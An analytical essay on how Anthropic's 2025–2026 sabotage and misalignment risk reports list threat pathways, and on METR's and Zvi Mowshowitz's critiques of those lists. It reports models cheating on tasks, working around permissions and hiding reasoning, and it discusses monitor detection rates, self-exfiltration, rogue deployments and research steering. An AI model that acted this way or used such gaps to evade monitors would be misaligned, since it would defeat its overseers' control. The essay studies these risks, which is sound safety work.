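Anthropic has no confident ranking of the nine pathways by expected harm, which combines how likely an outcome is with how severe it would be. A more likely outcome does not necessarily have greater expected harm. If a leak had a 5% chance of happening and did one unit of harm, it would have the same expected harm as a rogue deployment with a 0.1% chance and 50 units. Anthropic also gives no probabilities, because it could not reach a consensus on a precise estimate. The ratings in its table are therefore mainly a guide to which evidence applies to which pathway. They don't indicate where a developer should spend its next month of effort, which was the purpose of Greenblatt's ranking.

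Anthropic is more specific about what would make its conclusion unreliable. It lists 13 claims that the report relies on and gives examples of changes that would cast doubt on each, unless further investigation resolved the doubt.

| What the conclusion relies on | Example of a change that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| An alignment audit of every widely deployed model | Anthropic puts a newly fine-tuned model into broad use |
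| No known coherent misaligned goals beyond those discussed | A new audit has worrying findings relevant to the pathways |
| Audit methods that can find dangerous goals | A deliberately misaligned model gets past all the methods |
| Tests that can reveal an ability to deceive | A new technique more than halves the failure rate on a sabotage test |
| No major new capabilities | Reasoning improves by three months' worth of early-2025 progress, or much more of it happens outside readable text |
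| Capabilities close to what training should produce | Ability at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning, then declines without explanation |
| Many forms of monitoring | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see how a model behaves where a pathway clearly applies |
| People taking part in critical safety and security research | A model does nearly all of it and no expert regularly reviews it in depth |
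| Security against backdoors | A similar model proves able to insert an effective one |
| Security of the weights | A similar model proves able to exfiltrate them |
| No major government relying heavily on Claude | Credible reports of such reliance on any language model where Claude is in use |
| No other major developer using Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic can't stop or mitigate it |
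| Gradual progress | A model has five times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, or an equivalent jump in pretraining |

Some of these conditions soon failed. Anthropic extended its conclusion to Claude Opus 4.1 but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which it had released before finishing the report. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were better at recognising when they were being tested. By February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 described a model that could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, and its list of eight pathways no longer included leaks. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its newest models "low rather than very low".

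The changes in the table do not include the discovery of a new pathway. New audit findings count if they are relevant to "the pathways discussed here", and an unexpected, egregious act by an audited model counts only if it could substantially raise the risk of one of those pathways. Anthropic presents these as examples and would presumably take any alarming incident seriously. Under a literal reading, though, an incident outside the listed pathways might not reopen the case.

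Anthropic had several ways to notice unlisted misbehaviour. Staff routinely reported odd behaviour, and an automated monitor checked a sample of what Claude Code did for most employees. A researcher then read the most suspicious actions, on the order of ten out of 50,000 each week. Someone reading these may recognise a danger that nobody had listed. But Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have "no clear path to catastrophe". The first sign of an unlisted pathway could easily fit that description, because nobody would yet have worked out how it could lead to catastrophe.

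## Anthropic's 2026 reports and the risk outside the listed pathways

Anthropic changed its list of pathways three times in the ten months after its 2025 pilot report. In August 2026, it also added a separate term to its analysis for the risk outside the list, with a numbered claim that this risk is low.

### Nine pathways, then eight, six and eight again

In February 2026, Anthropic published two reports with the same list of eight pathways. One is a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The other, the *Risk Report* (2026), assesses Anthropic's models as a whole, and its sabotage chapter is nearly identical to the Opus 4.6 report. Both reports omit the leak pathway.

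Anthropic gives no reason for this omission in the Opus 4.6 report's description of the threat model or its discussion of the pathways. It may have dropped leaks because it considered them the furthest of the nine from direct catastrophic harm, although it had also called them the least well mitigated.

Omitting leaks from the new list affects the argument about unlisted pathways. In the Opus 4.6 report, as in the pilot, Anthropic's general evidence about the model is least reassuring for pathways that need only a few simple actions. Leaks were the clearest example of such a pathway, and nothing on the new list replaces them.

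In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview shortened the list to six pathways, this time giving a reason. Only a small group of outside customers could use the model, so Anthropic did not consider the two pathways that depend on outside use: research sabotage at other AI developers and decision sabotage in major governments. Anthropic later made Claude Fable 5 generally available and wrote in its system card that there were now "new pathways from which harm could arise". The August Risk Report restored both pathways but still omitted leaks.

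| Report | Pathways | Anthropic's claim about other pathways | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 9 | For any severe pathway, one can argue from the evidence that it is largely mitigated | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 (both reports) | 8 | The listed pathways and similar ones cover the vast majority of the risk | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | 6 | The same as in February | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
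| August 2026 | 8 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Low |

The claim about other pathways became weaker in February, because covering "the vast majority" of the risk could still leave a severe pathway that the evidence doesn't address. In February and April, as in the pilot, Anthropic declined to argue that its list was sufficient. Four months later, it made "Threat modeling is sufficient" one of its main claims. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Anthropic had always called its pathways "sufficiently representative". But Anthropic needs more support to claim that its list is sufficient than it needed when it declined to argue the point.

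### Changes in what the list covers

A list can also grow or shrink when its author changes the definition of a relevant harm. In February, Anthropic said that a model might raise the risk of catastrophe through "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes" but included the side effects of misaligned actions. Under the April definition, the harm counts if a model knowingly gets around a restriction to finish a task and accidentally weakens the company's security, but not if it writes a bug that has the same effect.

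Anthropic also replaced "sabotage" with "undermining" and "catastrophic" with "significantly harmful" in April. The new words suit its main concern about Mythos Preview, that the model sometimes took misaligned actions to get past obstacles in difficult tasks. Anthropic thought that an attempt at self-exfiltration would most likely result from an especially egregious workaround of this kind. It also thought it at least somewhat plausible that the model would launch a rogue internal deployment to get around permissions or rate limits.

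The pilot had paid more attention to models with hidden aims, but the same pathways could also cover a reckless model. This is an advantage of building a list around intermediate outcomes, because Anthropic could list the theft of weights without predicting why a model would copy them.

Other changes excluded some harms. When Anthropic trains a new model on an older model's ordinary outputs, the new model often picks up the older one's tendencies. In April, Anthropic excluded this from the pathway about poisoned training data, reasoning that it would not result from a misaligned action by Mythos Preview and that future safeguards would probably account for it. The definition is reasonable, but it means bad tendencies could pass from one model to the next without following any listed pathway.

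Anthropic also changed the conditions that would make it reconsider. The pilot had relied on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic drops that condition and says it expects some other frontier developers to use the model. The April report has no table of conditions. Instead, Anthropic says it will probably redo the analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change its assessment. The report has no rule for reopening the analysis if someone discovers a new pathway for an existing model.

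### Weaker mitigations and an unchanged claim

Anthropic's ratings of the two recurring mitigating factors, lack of propensity and monitoring, fell for five pathways between October 2025 and April 2026 and rose for none.

| Pathway | Lack of propensity: October, February, April | Monitoring: October, February, April |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Strong, strong, moderate | Weak, weak, weak |
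| Poisoned training data | Strong, strong, moderate | Moderate, moderate, weak |
| Self-exfiltration | Moderate, moderate, moderate | Strong, moderate, weak |
| Rogue internal deployment | Moderate, moderate, weak | Weak, weak, weak |
| Decision sabotage in governments | Strong, strong, not considered | Moderate, weak, not considered |

Anthropic says its monitoring improved between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the lower ratings in April probably reflect a more capable model. For rogue internal deployment, Anthropic adds a moderate rating for a separate reason, that the model would be unlikely to use such a deployment for harm.

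Anthropic can rely only on general factors like these against pathways that nobody has listed. If these factors weakened for the listed pathways, they probably weakened for the unlisted ones too. Yet in April Anthropic repeated, word for word, its February claim that the listed pathways and similar ones cover the vast majority of the risk.

### The August decomposition

The August report covers events up to 15 July 2026 and concerns two models, Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

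Anthropic defines this risk as the catastrophic harm to expect from the models' misaligned computations, after allowing for the harm that safeguards prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution that Anthropic has written for its models. Anthropic then divides the risk into three parts:

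total risk = R(eight) + R(other) + R(engineered)

R(engineered) is the harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately caused, for instance by poisoning the training data. All other misalignment is "naturally emerging". R(eight) is the harm it causes through the eight listed pathways, and R(other) is the harm through any other pathway.

Like Redwood Research's clusters, the three parts come from yes-or-no questions, so together they cover all risk as Anthropic defines it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls that definition an accounting identity. He agrees it is true but doubts it is useful, because he doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harm from individual computations.

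Anthropic analyses R(eight) in the most detail. It separates misalignment it has reason to think exists from misalignment that is still unknown. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, occurring across a broad range of inputs, in which case it should show up in training or testing. Or it may depend on a context so narrow that testers could plausibly miss it. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies the likelihood of the misalignment, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

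| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | Low in combination with likelihood (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

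The other two parts get one claim each. Claim 7 is that R(other) is low because the threat modelling is sufficient. Claim 8 is that R(engineered) is low because a capable hidden flaw would be hard to insert without detection, and because few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects to the argument about motives because someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended.

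### Unlisted risk outside the new term

R(other) doesn't contain all the unlisted risk. Suppose a model copied its weights out by a method that nobody at Anthropic had considered. The harm would still count towards R(eight), because self-exfiltration is a listed pathway. Harm from engineered misalignment counts towards R(engineered) whether or not it follows a listed pathway.

Some harms don't enter the sum. Mowshowitz passes on Nate Soares's point that a model could create misaligned systems without being misaligned itself, if it is careless when it launches other agents or trains a new model. Under Anthropic's definition, this would count as a failure of competence.

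The sum also covers only one of the report's three threat models. The others concern automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic includes a term for missing pathways, but none for catastrophes outside all three threat models. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not a separate threat model, especially since Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of cybersecurity incidents.

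The analysis also relies on the list to define "severe" misalignment, which in Mowshowitz's paraphrase is misalignment that could contribute to one of the priority pathways. Claims 3 and 4 cover only severe misalignment, so they don't directly address tendencies that are dangerous in other ways. A model that habitually publishes confidential files might not count as severely misaligned, because leaks are no longer on the list. Mowshowitz worries that definitions like this encourage people to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter.

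### What a separate term changes

R(other) is still an improvement. The February and April reports briefly discussed other pathways after analyzing the listed ones, but did not separately rate the risk from those other pathways. A reader could easily mistake the risk on the listed pathways for the total. In August, Anthropic had to rate the remaining risk and defend the rating, and critics could challenge Claim 7 without disputing anything else.

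The separate term also limits how low the overall rating can be, because a sum of harms can't be smaller than any of its parts. Mowshowitz points out that if the risk from engineered misalignment (Claim 8) is low, the total is at least low. The same is true of Claim 7. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" an overall rating of very low, and said it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. The labels have no strict definitions, as Mowshowitz also notes, but on any consistent reading, better safeguards for the eight pathways could not bring the total below the other two parts.

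R(other) doesn't provide a way to estimate the risk it represents. Anthropic can argue about each factor of R(eight) separately and look for evidence on each, but R(other) has a single rating. A developer therefore can't use it to decide whether to spend another month working on the listed pathways or searching for missing ones.

### The evidence for Claim 7

Anthropic gives two main reasons to accept Claim 7. The first is that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. The second is that it believes it has a strong case for each pathway that either harm is unlikely or Anthropic would detect and stop it.

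One reader who published a summary of the report found this argument unsatisfying. As the reader understands it, the argument is that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these are the best it could come up with. The objection is largely right, because effort alone doesn't show that the search was likely to find a missing pathway.

All eight pathways in the August report were already in the pilot, so in ten months of revisions Anthropic removed and restored pathways but never added a new one. The pilot team may have found everything important, or later teams may have started from the existing list and so were likely to miss whatever the pilot team had missed.

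Anthropic's arguments about each of the eight pathways are mainly evidence about R(eight). They support Claim 7 only if unlisted pathways resemble the listed ones. Mowshowitz disputes this step. He considers the threat modelling useful and necessary but "not sufficient for the role it is assigned", because ruling out eight threats doesn't rule out everything else.

Mowshowitz compares the problem to testing a machine-learning model. Developers keep some examples out of the training data and test the model on those, because a model can do well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. He argues that the eight pathways would be good evidence about unexpected threats only if Anthropic had not thought explicitly about how to handle them. But Anthropic designed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, and it instructs its monitors to look for anything that contributes to one of them.

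Anthropic could reply that much of the monitoring is more general. Mowshowitz says the monitors also look for deception of users, weakened security, deliberate sabotage of an assigned task and attempts to avoid oversight. A monitor that catches deception may catch it in an unlisted pathway. Mowshowitz would go further and have monitors flag anything they can't explain. This seems a good idea, because the first sign of an unlisted threat may just look strange. The reader who found Claim 7 unsatisfying also sympathizes with the difficulty, and wonders whether empirical work on unknown risks simply has to rely on best guesses.

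Anthropic could come closer to Mowshowitz's test by having one team design safeguards after seeing only some of the pathways, then having another team assess how well those safeguards handle the rest. Someone would still have thought of the remaining threats, but the designers would not have prepared for them.

Leaks show that an unlisted pathway may be well known. If a naturally misaligned model caused catastrophic harm by leaking secrets, and the harm followed none of the eight pathways, it would belong in R(other). Claim 7 therefore depends on a judgement that leaks do too little harm to matter, as well as on a failure to think of other pathways. Anthropic's published reasoning about the harm from leaks comes from the pilot, which assessed a much less capable model.

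### Dependence on the models' limited covert abilities

Claim 1 of the August report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities they would need to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence is that the models are poor at reasoning in ways people can't read, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Anthropic says in the report that it is concerned about being wrong about this, and that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

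Claim 7 is especially open to doubt. Anthropic has seen no catastrophic pathway emerge outside the eight, but, as with a red team that finds nothing, this is reassuring only if Anthropic would probably have noticed one. A model with strong covert capabilities could hide such a pathway.

The April report suggests models are getting better at hiding what they do. Anthropic found Mythos Preview more reliable than earlier models at writing reasoning that conceals what it is doing. It still struggled to do this subtly, though less than they did.

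A model's covert abilities also affect whether harm can be stopped once it has begun. In the August report, Anthropic argues that most threats inside the company would require a model to make several attempts, many of them where monitors can see them. The monitors would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic would then respond. This argument could extend to an unlisted pathway, but it would be weaker there. Suppose a model makes ten independent attempts and half of them, on average, are open to monitoring. If a monitor detects 40% of the attempts it sees, the chance of catching at least one is about 89%. If it detects only 5%, because it has no instructions on what to look for or because the model disguises its actions well, the chance falls to about 22%.

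Irreversible harm leaves less room for this kind of correction. Anthropic argues that irreversible threats from use inside the company would probably be self-exfiltration or a persistent rogue internal deployment, and that it would probably stop both in time. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic relies on Claim 7 to justify concentrating on these two. A mistake in Claim 7 could therefore make the estimate for the listed pathways too low as well. Leaks are one possible source of such a mistake. Nobody can recall a published secret, so Anthropic can leave leaks out of this part of the argument only if it is right that none would be catastrophic.

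## What outside reviewers found missing

Anthropic's staff wrote each of these lists and judged whether it was long enough. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments: the 2025 pilot report, the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the part of the February 2026 Risk Report about automated research. It has also assessed four AI developers using a method that depends less on a list of routes.

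### The step from nine pathways to the overall risk

In its October 2025 review of the pilot, METR picked out Anthropic's main claims and rated the reasoning and information behind each. One claim was that sabotage risk is low overall if each of the nine pathways contributes little risk. METR rated this claim separately from those about individual pathways. It agreed with the claim and gave it the best grade, "sufficient", for both reasoning and information, meaning any problems were minor.

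A separate rating is useful because a reviewer who only checks the pathways one at a time could approve all nine without asking whether there is a tenth. But the review only rates the step, so readers can't tell whether METR searched for other pathways or just found Anthropic's choice reasonable. How reassuring the rating is depends on how hard the reviewers looked, as it does when a red team finds nothing.

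METR found a gap in two of the pathways, diffuse sandbagging and targeted sabotage of safety research. Anthropic had concentrated on how well a model carries out research, such as how long it takes to implement an experiment. METR thought this neglected "steering", in which a model influences what a research team works on. Suppose a team normally completes twelve experiments a year. If a model tripled the time each one takes, the team would complete only four, and someone would probably notice the delay. But by persuading the team to study the wrong question, the model could waste all twelve experiments, even if every one finished on time.

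The pathways on the list did not include steering as an attack route. METR called steering "similarly important" to execution but classed the omission as a minor issue, very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. Greenblatt had described something close to steering seven months earlier, an agent that steers its safety research towards a result of its own choosing. Anthropic could have found this route by comparing its pathways with published lists.

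METR was more concerned about how Anthropic had rated the complexity of some pathways. Anthropic rated targeted sabotage as highly complex and poisoning training data as moderately complex, but METR could not see how Anthropic had arrived at these ratings. The steps a model would need to take probably depend on Anthropic's precautions. METR thought that without any precautions, current models might already be capable of such sabotage.

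An unexplained rating can also hide an incomplete list. Anthropic judged complexity by the hardest single action a pathway requires. If a pathway contains several attack routes, a model could choose the one whose hardest action is easiest:

complexity of a pathway = the minimum, over all its routes, of the hardest action in each route

A pathway's complexity rating depends on its easiest route, so adding an overlooked route can lower the rating but never raise it. If analysts know of five ways to poison training data, and each requires at least one moderately difficult action, they will rate the pathway as moderately complex. If they have missed a sixth way that needs only easy actions, the correct rating is low. Reviewers can't check for this mistake unless the developer says which routes it considered.

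METR also had doubts about the general evidence, which is the only evidence Anthropic has against a pathway it hasn't listed. It agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, but only "mostly agreed" that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model might have learned not to write down misaligned reasoning, and might recognise a test without reasoning about it. It considered these possibilities unlikely to create significant risk in a model as limited as Opus 4, but they concern simple behaviour, where Anthropic's general evidence was already least reassuring.

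### What the reviewers could see and ask

METR began its review on 20 August 2025, and the final version covers the draft that Anthropic shared on 26 October. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and some internal evidence, answered written questions, and completed an assurance checklist in which it was asked to confirm assumptions that METR expected to rely on. METR also interviewed one employee. Some of these methods were more likely than others to reveal an omitted route.

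| Method | What METR used it for | Could it reveal an omitted route? |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted report | To read the hidden details about training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Probably not, because the authors chose what to discuss |
| Written questions | To get more detail on five topics, such as the accuracy of monitors | Sometimes, but most followed up on what Anthropic had already said |
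| Assurance checklist | To ask about ten assumptions | Yes, if Anthropic recognised that something relevant was missing |
| Employee interview | To check Anthropic's answers to the checklist | Yes, but one person sees only part of the company |

The most useful checklist item for finding omissions was METR's request that Anthropic confirm the model had no "surprising affordances or innovations" that METR hadn't been told about and that would substantially change the capabilities relevant to the threats. An affordance is something the model's setting allows it to do. One of METR's examples was a scratchpad shared between many instances of the model. Part of the reassurance about Opus 4 was that it starts each conversation afresh, but with a shared scratchpad, one instance could leave a plan for the others.

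METR could ask this question without thinking of an attack route, but Anthropic could answer it correctly only if it recognised that a feature was both surprising and relevant. METR can't publish the answers, so readers don't know whether Anthropic confirmed the assumption.

A developer can also be wrong about its own model. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The finding weakened some of the evidence Anthropic relied on for every pathway, though it didn't add a new one.

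METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers. By the time METR published its review, it had spoken to only one such employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Bowman says the authors had to gather information from hundreds of people over six months. Interviewing more of those people might reveal missing routes, since those who work with a model every day may know about permissions or skipped checks that the authors don't know about.

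METR also acknowledged that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. A developer could probably have deliberately kept a pathway off the list.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which reviews the company's safety arguments internally, wrote a second review. Anthropic gave this team and its other technical employees access to all the redacted text. According to Bowman and colleagues, both the internal reviewers and METR endorsed the assessment of the level of risk but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern, and thought they could have resolved some disagreements with more time.

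A reviewer might think the list is missing several pathways but still agree that the risk is very low, because the model makes too many mistakes to succeed by any of them. The reviewer would have to revise their view of the risk as soon as a more capable model arrived, even if the list stayed the same. Internal reviewers are well placed to notice a missing pathway because they know how the company uses its models, but they may share the authors' assumptions.

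### The review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February 2026 and a revision from 3 March. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the February version because that review covers the report as METR originally received it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version and lists the issues METR dropped after Anthropic's changes.

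In October, METR had agreed that low risk on each of nine pathways would indicate low risk overall. In March it agreed to the same claim for the new report's eight pathways, without commenting on the removal of leaks. Accepting both lists is consistent if leaks contribute very little risk, but METR didn't say that they do. A reader who looked only at the ratings wouldn't know that the list had become shorter. Future reviewers could avoid this by comparing each list with the previous one.

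METR came closest to identifying a missing pathway in one of the dropped issues, which concerns misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Such misalignment can spread between instances of the model, for example through messages that contain its trigger. Anthropic had argued that a human operator would probably notice if such information reached hundreds of instances over a few days. METR agreed about instances inside the company but not about those outside. METR thought that by limiting its overall assessment to internal use, Anthropic had "assumed away" the threat of misalignment spreading outside the company and then reaching instances inside it.

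METR classed this as a minor issue and dropped it after the revisions. It had also asked Anthropic to explain more clearly which capabilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a form that tests could disprove. METR dropped this issue too, which resembled its complaint about the complexity ratings in the pilot. So Anthropic sometimes fixes such gaps when a reviewer points them out, though the same kind of gap can return in the next report.

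METR still objected to the removal of the pilot's condition that no other major developer uses Claude at scale. It wanted Anthropic to restore this condition because another developer might have weaker safeguards and so give the model more opportunities for sabotage. The list of pathways still included research sabotage at other developers, but the removed condition was one of those under which Anthropic could treat that pathway as well controlled.

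METR disagreed mainly about Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and investigations meant to show whether Opus 4.6 has dangerous aims. METR thought the model might recognise many of the tests as artificial, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For instance, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR thought other misalignment of similar severity could also have gone undetected.

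METR thought this weakened the case against diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and sabotage of decisions in governments, the three pathways for which Anthropic had rated the model's lack of propensity as strong. The same doubt applies to any pathway missing from the list.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence covers unlisted routes as well as listed ones, because a model in real use isn't restricted to the routes on a list. But if some unlisted route led to a visible incident once a year on average, about 93% of four-week periods would still pass without one. Successful covert sabotage might not produce a visible incident at all.

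METR suggested that Anthropic study how AI systems are used across the company, what opportunities for sabotage these uses create, and whether behaviour that might precede sabotage is becoming more common. Such a survey would be a more direct way to look for omissions. It would start from the work that models actually do, much as a hazard analysis starts from a diagram of the system. It might reveal, for example, an agent that can cancel other teams' experiments, even if nobody had considered one when writing the pathways. The survey would need regular updates because staff keep finding new uses for models.

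### Large acceleration short of full automation

The February 2026 Risk Report also had a section on automated research and development, which covered the risk that AI could speed up research, especially on AI itself, enough to lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in any key field. METR reviewed the section in March and April and found a serious gap in the argument.

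Ruling out full automation, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains, does not rule out a dramatic increase in the speed of research. AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people still chose the overall direction. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work and does it almost instantly, while the rest takes people as long as before. Then:

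speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

If f is 90%, research goes ten times as fast, although people still do a tenth of the work. At 50%, it goes only twice as fast. A developer that checks only whether f has reached 100% would record "not automated" in both cases.

Anthropic had named full automation as a pathway to dangerously fast progress but left out partial automation. Automation is a matter of degree, and some of the danger may come before a model reaches full automation. The omission is easy to miss because full automation looks like a threshold that a model must cross before it becomes dangerous.

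METR also questioned Anthropic's use of AI research as an early indicator for other fields. The indicator works only if AI research is automated before other kinds of dangerous research, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this was likely but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of AI and human expert performance in each field. It did not investigate the question deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, and it did not review the Risk Report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Approval from one outside reviewer is weak evidence about threats outside that reviewer's expertise.

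The evidence on full automation was weak too. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "below 50%". Five initially chose a higher one, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

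METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. It rated its agreement with the step from "not close to full automation" to "low risk" as "uncertain", whereas it had agreed with the step from eight pathways to low overall risk. This difference may partly reflect how easy the two arguments are to check. A reviewer can refute the claim that nothing short of full automation is dangerous with one example, but has to search widely to find a pathway missing from the list of eight.

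METR started its review on 6 March and shared the completed versions with Anthropic on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the section nor METR's review applied to.

### A section on risks not considered

After reading Anthropic's February Risk Report, Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who later criticised the August report, suggested that future reports include a section called "Risks Not Considered". In it, Anthropic would explain why it left risks out, covering every omitted risk that another major developer names in its safety plan or model documentation. Mowshowitz thought a sentence or two would be enough in some cases.

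Stating why a threat was left out would take little effort and would make disagreements about scope easier to see. For example, if Anthropic had written in February that leaks were too far removed from catastrophe to matter, METR and other readers could have disputed that reason. Mowshowitz could likewise have responded to a stated reason for leaving cyberattacks out of the August report's main threat models.

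The proposal also checks its list against other developers' lists, which helps if they have thought of different threats. However, developers read one another's reports and employ people with similar training, so their lists may have the same gaps. Capture-recapture has the same problem when reviewers think alike. A section on excluded risks can't include a risk that nobody has named, and it probably wouldn't reveal a missing attack route such as steering, because safety plans rarely go into that much detail.

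Mowshowitz also thought the pathways relied too heavily on a model being hostile. If Opus 4.6 somehow caused a catastrophe, he would expect it to have used persuasion and social engineering rather than a long series of technical tricks, perhaps while believing it was being helpful. A developer could use the new section to explain such assumptions as well as list excluded risks. Readers would then know, for example, that a pathway labelled "sabotage" did not cover harm from a model that meant well.

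### Conditions that apply to every route

METR took a different approach in its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Shlegeris defines a rogue deployment as one without the developer's safety measures, but many cases would meet both definitions.

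METR organises the evidence under three headings. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. If all three are necessary for a rogue deployment, then:

P(rogue deployment) ≤ the smallest of P(means), P(motive) and P(opportunity)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probabilities are 90% for means, 5% for motive and 60% for opportunity. The chance of a rogue deployment is then at most 5%, whichever route the agents might use. This bound has no term for unlisted risk, unlike the bound on a threat list. Multiplying the three probabilities would give 2.7%, but that is correct only if the conditions are independent. They may not be, since a more capable model might have both better means and more opportunities to get past the safeguards.

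It is hard to establish that a condition fails. To show that agents lack the means or the opportunity, an assessor may still have to consider every route.

| Condition | What would rule it out | Does this require a list of routes? |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Agents are unable to carry out any route | Yes, unless they lack an ability that every route needs |
| Motive | Agents would not attempt any route | Much less, because the claim is about the agents' aims |
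| Opportunity | Safeguards would stop every route | Yes, unless one safeguard blocks them all |

If every rogue deployment needed computing power, for example, and agents could not obtain any without a person's approval, an assessor could rule out opportunity without listing what the agents might do next. Someone would still have to check for other ways to obtain computing power, but that search would be narrower than one covering everything the agents might do.

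Showing that an agent lacks a motive seems to be the best way to avoid relying on a complete threat list, since an agent that would never attempt a rogue deployment won't use a route that nobody has thought of, but motive is hard to test. Redwood Research argues in a post that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim, and notes that METR's report also depends on them, although METR is more uncertain about them than the developers are. Redwood also considers existing tests of covert abilities weak, because models probably recognise the tests and could deliberately underperform. Such underperformance would also affect estimates of means and opportunity.

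The conditions must also be necessary. A human accomplice could do the parts that agents can't, so a rogue deployment might occur even if the agents lacked the means to start one alone. An agent could also leave others running by mistake, without anyone knowing and without a harmful motive. An assessor can define the conditions to include accomplices and accidents, but only after thinking of them. Omitting such a case from the conditions is more serious than missing an attack route, because it affects the bound for every route.

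### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal" rogue deployments during the assessment period (16 February to 16 March 2026). It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust against security and monitoring measures. METR expected the plausible level of robustness to increase substantially within months.

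METR needs only one plausible route to show that a small rogue deployment is plausible, and finding more would strengthen that conclusion. Its reassuring conclusion, that agents could not make a deployment highly robust, is more vulnerable to omissions because it depends on judging that no available route would work. An unlisted method of hiding or surviving a shutdown could make that conclusion wrong.

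METR had better evidence than in its earlier reviews. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress. METR tested models itself instead of mainly assessing a developer's argument. It also drew on a separate red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic that an Anthropic employee started.

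The assessment was designed to be repeated and to cover all of a company's internal use of AI, whether or not the company is about to release a model. This reduces the risk that a reviewer approves a report on one model while the company's staff are already using a stronger one. It also makes it less likely that a threat is left out because no single report covers it, such as one that requires several models to work together. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

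But the assessment covers only one unacceptable outcome, rogue deployment. Under Redwood Research's classification, a model can cause a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, for instance by sabotaging a successor's alignment while all the safety measures are operating. A model could also leak secrets during an authorised task. Evidence about means and motive might be relevant to both threats, but a low risk of rogue deployment would not show that either was unlikely. With METR's method, an assessor depends less on listing the routes to an outcome but must still decide which outcomes to examine.

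The terms of participation could also hide gaps. METR allowed any company to withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn because METR found a serious weakness in its monitoring, readers would not know. The findings are therefore weak evidence about companies other than the four.

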